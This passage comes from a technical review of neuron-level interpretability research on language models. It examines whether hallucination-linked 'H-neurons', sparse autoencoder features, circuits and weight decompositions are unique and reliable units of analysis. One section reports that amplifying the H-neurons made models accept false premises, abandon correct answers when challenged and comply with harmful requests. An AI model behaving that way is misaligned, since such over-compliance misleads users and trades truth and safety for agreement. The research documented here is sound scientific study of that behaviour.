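3. Train a probe to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else. The neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons.

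The measure of contribution, called CETT, is

CETT = ‖n × v‖ / ‖m‖

where n is the neuron's activation, v is its output vector, m is the output of the whole MLP block, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.

A weaker penalty selects more H-neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the highest sum of two scores, the probe's accuracy on new examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the H-neurons suppressed. This favours sets of neurons that can be suppressed without much damage to the model's trivia answers.

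They tested six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the smallest, Gemma 3 4B, the set contained about 35 neurons. A probe on these neurons classified 76.9% of new TriviaQA answers correctly, where guessing would score 50%. But a probe on the same number of random neurons scored 62.0%, so nearly half of the improvement over guessing didn't require those particular neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, about nine neurons gave 70.1% accuracy on TriviaQA but only 43.1%, worse than guessing, on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine.

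Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, repeat false information from the prompt, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that H-neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. The trend wasn't uniform, and Gemma 3 4B, for example, abandoned correct answers more often at first and then less often. The experiment also compared different scalings of the same neurons, so it doesn't show whether scaling other neurons would have a similar effect.

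### Detection in the re-examination

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. Each has 348,160 MLP neurons. They trained a separate probe for each model on each of three question sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (general questions).

Their method differs from the original in several ways. They fixed the strength of the penalty in advance and selected only two to nine neurons per probe. They counted every neuron with a nonzero weight, so their sets may include neurons that predict correct answers. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model that said "I don't know" ten times would count as hallucinating. Gao and colleagues excluded such cases. The new probes may therefore partly detect refusal.

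They report detection as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random false answer a higher score than a random correct one, so chance is 0.5. Gemma's AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, and MedGemma's was slightly lower on all three.

Cavus and colleagues say that their results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but they compare two different quantities: their AUROC minus 0.5, and the original difference in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on false and correct answers, allows a fairer comparison. Their probes trained on TriviaQA in Gemma 3 4B had a balanced accuracy of 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open. The original probe's accuracy was 77%, 71% and 71%. The test questions weren't selected in the same way, but the results suggest that a few neurons predict false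 answers about as well as Gao and colleagues claimed.

### Whether these are the only neurons that would do

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a behaviour is located in a few neurons. Three of these checks compare selections within one set of questions, and the table gives their results for Gemma 3 4B. The TriviaQA column comes from a repeat run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

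| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard index between bootstrap selections | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank highest under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 have a close correlate that the probe left out, as expected if the L1 penalty picks one neuron from each cluster. The L2 results are also consistent with such clusters, because an L2 penalty spreads weight across correlated neurons. If five copies share a total weight of 2, each gets 0.4 and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.5, even though the cluster's total weight is four times as large.

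Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only 49% of their variance, so many of these correlates may not be copies. The check also takes the best match among nearly 350,000 neurons. Chance alone shouldn't produce a match of 0.7 if the probes had a few hundred training examples, but ordinary neurons may well have matches this close too. Cavus and colleagues don't report whether they do.

CETT may exaggerate the similarity further. The scores of all the neurons in a layer are divided by ‖m‖, the length of the layer's output. If that length varies from answer to answer, the scores tend to rise and fall together even when the neurons' activations are unrelated. The measure also leaves out the direction of the output vector and the sign of the activation, so two neurons with perfectly correlated scores could have opposite effects on the answer.

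The bootstrap results are rough because they come from five resamples of very small sets. If two selections of four neurons share three, their Jaccard index is 3/5 = 0.6, so two such selections can pass the threshold of 0.7 only if they match completely. For sets of equal size, averages of 0.45 to 0.69 mean that two selections share about 62% to 82% of their neurons. Some neurons are clearly not selected by chance, since two random selections of this size from the whole model would almost never share any.

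Another of the five checks compares the neurons selected for different question sets and models. In Gemma, TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Gemma on TriviaQA also shared three neurons with MedGemma on BioASQ. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appears in both the four-neuron and three-neuron overlaps, which makes it the best candidate for a neuron with a general role. However, both overlaps involve Gemma on TriviaQA, so they aren't independent, and nobody has yet removed this neuron by itself.

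Probes transferred between question sets better than this overlap would suggest. A probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, compared with 0.97 for the BioASQ probe. In the overlap check, the NQ-Open probe used none of the BioASQ probe's eight neurons, although the transfer results come from separate runs and the selections may have differed slightly. The results suggest that different sets of neurons can each detect the same errors, though not equally well.

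The checks don't support the idea that only the selected neurons carry the hallucination signal. But they don't prove that the model has interchangeable neurons either, because a probe uses only the information in a neuron, and two neurons can carry the same information while having different functions in the model. A stronger test of uniqueness would remove the selected neurons from the data, train a new probe on the rest, and repeat this until accuracy fell. If the tenth set detected hallucinations almost as well as the first, it would mean very little that a neuron was in the first set.

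### How much control the neurons give

For the remaining check, Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random neurons in the same layers, using 500 questions and five random seeds. On TriviaQA, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% with the selected neurons zeroed and to 48.2% with the random ones zeroed. These drops amount to 12 and seven fewer correct answers out of 500.

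The researchers report that the drop of 2.4 points is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but their test compares the altered model with the intact one and doesn't test the one-point difference between the effects of the selected and random neurons. In MedGemma, altering the selected neurons lowered accuracy on BioASQ by 0.9 points, while altering the random ones raised it by 1.8. The evidence that the selected neurons have a special effect on accuracy is therefore weaker than the significance tests suggest.

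The experiment also measured accuracy rather than compliance, so it didn't repeat the original test of control. If H-neurons make a model more likely to guess, suppressing them could lower accuracy by replacing lucky guesses with refusals, which count as wrong. No independent test has confirmed or refuted the claim that H-neurons partly control over-compliance.

Redundancy could explain a small effect, because the correlated neurons are still active after the selected ones have been silenced. But the effect would also be small if the selected neurons reflected hallucination without contributing to it. Cavus and colleagues suggest a control that could help distinguish these explanations by suppressing neurons from the same correlated clusters instead of random ones. If the neurons in a cluster are interchangeable, suppressing the same number of unselected members should have about the same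 effect, and suppressing the whole cluster should have a much larger one. If the neurons only reflect hallucination, even suppressing the whole cluster should have little effect.

### A good ranking and a good probe

Researchers knew about some of these problems before anyone looked for H-neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) pointed out that studies often used the same probe to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking. A good probe could then achieve high accuracy even if the ranking was poor.

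To separate the two, they ranked neurons with one method and trained a different kind of probe on the top-ranked neurons. One probe was an ordinary linear classifier, and the other assumed that activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). They studied multilingual BERT and a similar model, using "neuron" in the looser sense (768 per layer). They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

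In almost half of the combinations, good rankings beat random ones, whichever probe each was paired with. In the rest, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best neurons. This is partly because the Gaussian probe tended to memorize which words had which label. For small groups of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own.

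Antverg and Belinkov also introduced a ranking that needs no probe. For a property with two values, such as past and present tense, each neuron's score is

score = | average activation on past-tense words − average activation on present-tense words |

A ranking that scores each neuron separately always gives two exact copies the same score, so it never keeps one and discards the other. But the top 50 neurons could in principle all be copies of a single signal, and the ranking wouldn't show this. A sparse probe avoids this problem by leaving out copies.

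This ranking was often worse for probing but better at finding neurons that the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model uses the top-ranked neurons by changing them and checking whether its prediction changed to another form of the same word, such as from "makes" to "made". For grammatical gender in Spanish, zeroing 50 neurons in an early layer never had this effect. Shifting the same 50 neurons towards their average values for the other gender produced the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases. In most settings, they could zero 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons without raising the error rate.

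Copies could explain the difference. Suppose two neurons each have the value +1 for feminine and −1 for masculine, and the model uses their sum. Zeroing one of them on a feminine word leaves a sum of 1, which still means feminine. But Antverg and Belinkov shifted the highest-ranked neuron by eight times the difference between its averages for the two genders. In the example, that changes the neuron from 1 to 1 − 8 × 2 = −15 and the sum to −14, which means masculine even though the copy hasn't changed. A shift this large can take a neuron far outside its normal range, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the neuron determines gender in ordinary use.

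### Rankings by consistency

An alternative to a probe is to look for neurons that contribute regularly to a kind of task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, measure how far each neuron pushes in the same direction as its whole MLP block:

e = n × (v · m) / ‖m‖

The symbols have the same meaning as in CETT. The values of e for all the neurons in a block add up to ‖m‖, so each is that neuron's share of the output's length. A negative value means that the neuron works against the rest. Wang and colleagues call a neuron consistent for a task if e has a large positive average and varies little. The score is a cautious estimate of the average, and for large samples it is approximately

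score = average of e − 1.645 × (standard deviation of e) / √(number of tokens)

The deduction for variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so it almost disappears when there are many. RACE used 98,560 tokens on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With that many tokens, a neuron with e = 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the others has an average of 0.01 and loses only about 5% of it. A neuron with e = 0.01 on every token scores almost the same, though it is far more consistent. With this much data, RACE comes close to ranking neurons by their average contribution.

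The ranking is fairly stable. In Qwen3-4B, the top 1% of MLP neurons chosen from 100 programming problems had a Jaccard index of 0.82 with those chosen from all 378, and even ten problems gave 0.58. These figures aren't directly comparable with the bootstrap results for H-neurons, because the smaller samples are drawn from the full set of problems and the selected sets of neurons are much larger. But redundancy shouldn't make a method switch between copies if it scores each neuron separately.

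The selected neurons also matter as a group. Wang and colleagues excluded neurons that rank highly on ordinary text, then set the top 1% of the remaining MLP neurons in each layer to zero. Qwen's score on MBPP+ fell from 82% to 3%, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 82%. Maths performance fell somewhat, from 94% to 85% on one benchmark. Setting only 0.1% of the neurons to zero lowered the MBPP+ score to 76%.

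Removing the top-ranked neurons can have such a large effect even when the ranking has missed other neurons the task depends on. Wang and colleagues removed the five top-scoring MLP neurons in each layer for maths, without excluding those that also rank highly on ordinary text, and accuracy on the same maths benchmark fell from 94% to 64%. When they instead removed the five neurons in each layer that most reliably push against their block's output, accuracy fell to 56%. The two groups can't overlap, because the first requires a positive average and the second a negative one. When the researchers excluded neurons that rank highly on ordinary text, removing opposing neurons no longer lowered accuracy.

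The choice of tokens also matters. When Wang and colleagues calculated the programming scores from only the first token of each answer, removing the top 1% left the MBPP+ score at 70% instead of 3%. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the largest models would give similarly stable rankings.

### Counting active neurons

Some studies measure how much of a model a task requires by counting active neurons. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) applies one such measure, the Model Utilization Index, to mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks. A neuron counts as activated on a prompt if its contribution is in the top 1% for its layer at any token of the response.

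Duplicates could change such a count without any change in what the model does. Suppose that the threshold is a contribution of 3 and that an engineer replaces a neuron contributing 8 with two copies that contribute 4 each. The output is the same, but the count rises from one to two. If the original neuron contributes 4, each copy contributes 2, and the count falls from one to zero. (In practice the threshold would also shift a little, because it depends on the other neurons in the layer.)

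The count could also change if a model uses different neurons for the same function. If each of 100 prompts activates ten neurons, the total is 10 when they are always the same ten, but 1,000 when every prompt activates a different ten, even if any ten would have worked. Li and Subramani found low reuse of neurons, which suggests that totals over many prompts could grow in this way. Longer answers may also raise the count, because a neuron has to pass the threshold at only one token.

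These effects are inferences from the definition, not experimental results. The effect of duplicates would be easy to test by splitting neurons in a trained model into half-strength copies and recalculating the index. The same caution applies to Singh and Sajjad's pooled counts. The share of selected neurons was about three times as high in a small Qwen model as in Llama-2-7B, but Qwen may need more neurons per question or may use different ones for different questions.

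## Whether other units of analysis avoid the problem

Some of the redundancy among neurons may come from treating neurons as the units of analysis. If two neurons always have the same activation, a researcher could describe them as one unit with a combined output, and the duplicate would disappear without any change to the model. A backup is harder to eliminate by redescribing the units, because the model produces the same output through a different mechanism when the first is removed.

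### Learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the vector of activations at one place in the model, z is a much longer vector of feature activations, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, and the TopK version keeps only the k largest. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖², in some versions with an added penalty on z. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and the set of these directions is called a dictionary. A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its features take the place of the block's neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

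A dictionary can merge duplicates. A transcoder can reproduce the joint output of two exact copies with one feature that points along v₁ + v₂, the sum of their output vectors. This uses one of its k active features instead of two, so training favours merging them. An ordinary transcoder can't merge the six "an" neurons this way because they are in six different layers, although a cross-layer transcoder might. A backup that is inactive in ordinary use may not get a feature, since the dictionary is trained only on activations that occur.

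Dictionaries can also add redundancy through feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured this in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features per dictionary, and counted two features as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. They found that 57% of the features in the smaller dictionary had more than one match in the larger one.

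Splitting can make a model look more varied than it is. Suppose a dictionary has one "an" feature for medical texts and another for recipes. Circuits for a medical prompt and a recipe would then have no "an" feature in common, even if the model handles both the same way. This could be one reason Li and Subramani found low reuse among learned features as well as neurons.

### Agreement between dictionaries

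In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, and found that SAEs with different random starting weights (seeds) shared only 30% of their features. If training recovered the features that the model really uses, it should find the same ones from any seed. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than those with ReLU and an L1 penalty. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

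Agreement was higher in GPT-2. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each, changing only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they checked whether each of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did. Many features reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, so the gap between 30% and 75% has no single obvious cause.

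Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though they removed four times as many unstable features to make up for those being active less often.

Some unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing. Three orthogonal features span a three-dimensional space, which another dictionary might describe with a feature that points equally along all three. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√3 = 0.58, which is too low for a match even though it lies in the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds occupy similar spaces. Part of that similarity follows from the size of the spaces, which have an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768. Any two 450-dimensional spaces of this kind must share at least 132 dimensions. But a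 classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another, which size alone wouldn't explain.

New SAEs built from the features most likely to reappear reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs after brief further training. Stability therefore needn't reduce reconstruction accuracy, but this method requires training several dictionaries first.

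How consistent features are across seeds also depends on the training objective. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders from five seeds and matched each feature with its closest counterpart from another seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 when the transcoders learned to reproduce each layer's output, but only 0.44 when they learned to reproduce the model's final predictions. Presumably many sets of intermediate features lead to the same prediction, so the second objective constrains the features less.

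### The case for neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers stopped using neurons as a unit of analysis too early. Earlier comparisons used coordinates of the MLP block's output, which make a poor baseline, and relied on integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead scored hidden-layer neurons with RelP, the second method in Li and Subramani's study of overlap.

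RelP calculates gradients in a simplified copy of the model in which nonlinear steps become multiplication by constants. For example, Swish(z) is z multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. RelP fixes that factor at its value on the current prompt. It does the same with the attention weights and with the number by which normalization divides the stream, and it halves the gradient through the product in a gated neuron so that the scores add up correctly from layer to layer. The score is

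score = (n − n′) × ∂m/∂n

where n and n′ are the neuron's activations on a prompt and its altered version, and m is the difference between the logits of two answers. It takes one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in these experiments.

Holding the factors fixed should help with some redundant neurons. In the earlier example of two copies, the output was min(3, h₁ + h₂) with both activations at 3. At those activations, this equals ½ × (h₁ + h₂). With the ½ held fixed, each copy scores 1.5, whereas activation times gradient gave 0. Llama has no such minimum, but dividing by the length of the stream makes the output level off in a similar way. A dormant backup still scores zero, because its activation is zero on both prompts.

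The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. A typical pair of prompts is "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", which call for "have" and "has". Arora and colleagues ranked neurons on 300 pairs for each of four sentence types, then tested the circuits on 40 new pairs, setting all other MLP neurons to their averages. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features from the MLP outputs, but RelP eliminated this difference. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, while the SAE circuits could include the SAE's error as an extra unit.

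The circuit is less compact when one counts connections. Reaching 80% faithfulness took roughly 100,000 connections among the 1,000 top-ranked neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They then looked for intermediate steps in how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found 257 neurons for this question in the chat version of the model. The researchers used automatically generated descriptions to pick out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, labeled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing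 the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states.

Steering the six-neuron "state" group did not change the top answer. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the model may not need it for this question, and steering the group can't show which. But scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the dataset's 50 questions. So at least one neuron has a large effect that the rest of the model doesn't cancel.

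This doesn't settle whether neurons are good units in general. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental obstacle to interpreting neurons. Even the sign of an activation can be too coarse a guide to what a neuron does, because, as *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) points out, the two inputs of a gated neuron can each be positive or negative, and the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions.

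### Why a small circuit can still be redundant

High faithfulness and low completeness limit how much redundancy there can be, but don't exclude it. In the example of two copies, a circuit containing only h₁ has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, because h₂ keeps the output at 3 after h₁ is removed. A completeness near zero, as in the agreement circuit, is therefore evidence against a full substitute outside the circuit.

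The circuit could still contain neurons that substitute for each other. A circuit with both copies of a neuron has the ideal scores, a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, even though either copy would be enough. Ranking by attribution makes this likely, since copies with equal scores enter the circuit together. The 200 neurons may contain several smaller sets that are each sufficient, as the six "an" neurons do.

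A small circuit also doesn't prove that the rest of the model plays no part. A commenter on the forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* notes that sorting by gradient would find a few neurons with a large effect even if neurons were random. As a rough model, suppose that each of Llama's 459,000 MLP neurons shifts the model's preference for one verb over another by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When these effects are added, most of them cancel, so the total is typically about √459,000, or 680. The 200 neurons with the largest upward effects average about 3.6 each and add up to roughly 720. Keeping only those 200 would reproduce the model's preference, and removing them would eliminate it, even though every other neuron also contributes.

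Real neurons aren't random, and testing on new sentences helps exclude neurons that mattered only by chance on the original ones. But a neuron with a small, steady effect on every sentence would pass that test. Comparing the circuit's size with what this kind of null model predicts would show how much of its compactness is specific to agreement.

### Models with few connections

Another approach is to train models whose parts are easier to separate, such as *weight-sparse transformers*, in which training forces most weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that these models' circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with similar pretraining loss. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks, and ablating their few units severely impaired performance.

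In principle, a limit on the number of nonzero weights discourages copies more directly than weight decay does. A neuron with ten input weights and five output weights uses 15 of the permitted total, and a copy uses another 15, however small the weights are. The smaller circuits are consistent with this reasoning, but they could also result from less superposition. Circuit size doesn't show how many copies remain, or whether a different circuit of the same size would also work.

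Weight sparsity makes these models less capable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes them as retaining only some ability to model language, but a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights appear to be individually interpretable, far more than in dense models. The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that weight sparsity could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, a model from 2018. It also notes that neurons and connections picked at random are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

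Researchers can apply the method to an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps called bridges that convert between the two models' activations. This could hide redundancy instead of removing it. If the dense model has six neurons for a function and the sparse model has one, a bridge can map all six onto the one. An explanation based on the sparse neuron would then be correct for the sparse model but wouldn't predict what happens when someone ablates one of the dense model's six.

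### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version, partly because singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into simple pieces, can't separate mechanisms in superposition. That version took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more practical, but applied it only to models slightly larger than before. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose a full language model this way, using the four-layer model on which they also tested transcoders.

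One method writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token. Training keeps the number of important subcomponents small. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant ones is weakened or removed.

Exact duplicates in one layer can merge under this scheme. If the two neurons have output vectors v₁ and v₂, their part of the output matrix is

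v₁e₁ᵀ + v₂e₂ᵀ = ½(v₁ + v₂)(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ + ½(v₁ − v₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ

where e₁ᵀ and e₂ᵀ pick out the two activations. When both activations equal n, the first piece gives n × (v₁ + v₂) and the second gives zero. One subcomponent does all the work, and the other is unimportant on every input.

The rule also ensures that at least one neuron in a redundant pair is marked as important, but it doesn't determine which. With min(3, h₁ + h₂), marking both neurons as unimportant breaks the rule because removing both changes the output, but marking either one alone as important satisfies it. Training favours fewer important parts, so it favours marking only one neuron without favouring h₁ or h₂ in particular, much like a probe with an L1 penalty.

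In one case from the attention layers, changing the unit of analysis removes apparent redundancy. Several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens, which makes them look like substitutes for one another. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair of subcomponents that spans the heads, and removing one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. But they also found some redundancy that remained after the decomposition. Two other pairs in the same layer, both involved in recognizing phrases such as "it is", had mostly overlapping roles.

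The method seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They also report that only 2.7% of subcomponents had more than one match in a larger decomposition, compared with 57% for transcoders. This is weaker evidence because few subcomponents match across runs. Between runs with different seeds, the average cosine similarity with the closest counterpart was 0.48 for output directions, 0.52 for input directions, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents, which have to match in both.

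The decomposition is also imperfect. The original model had a loss of 2.71. With only the important subcomponents active, the loss was 2.94, which the original had reached after 12% of its training. The rule about combinations holds only approximately. A search for the most damaging combination made the output diverge by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 25 after 160. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as training the model, and each step also involved a large helper network and a search for damaging combinations. Llama-3.1-8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model, and nobody has yet shown that the method works at that scale.

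### Comparing the units

Better units can remove duplicates that arise only from how researchers divide up a layer, but not a second way of producing the same output. Using them also requires researchers to make new choices. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition and suggest there may be a space of equally good ones.

| Unit | Uniqueness | Stability across inputs | Cost |
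|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | The same neurons in every analysis, but different sets can suffice | Few top-ranked neurons recur across the prompts of a task | No extra training; one backward pass per prompt with RelP |
| Neuron communities | Different subsets of a community can suffice | Some community passes all the tests on about 10% of prompts | Attribution on ten million prompts |
| SAE and transcoder features | 30% of features shared between seeds in one study, 75% reappearing on average in another | Splitting can assign different features to similar inputs | A trained dictionary for each location, plus reconstruction error |
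| Units in weight-sparse models | Small circuits that are necessary and sufficient, with no proof that they are the only ones | Good evidence only within simple tasks | A new model with less capability |
| Weight subcomponents | Average similarity of 0.28 between seeds | About 2% of those in use matter at any one token, and extra capacity doesn't split them | Costly training, so far only for small models |
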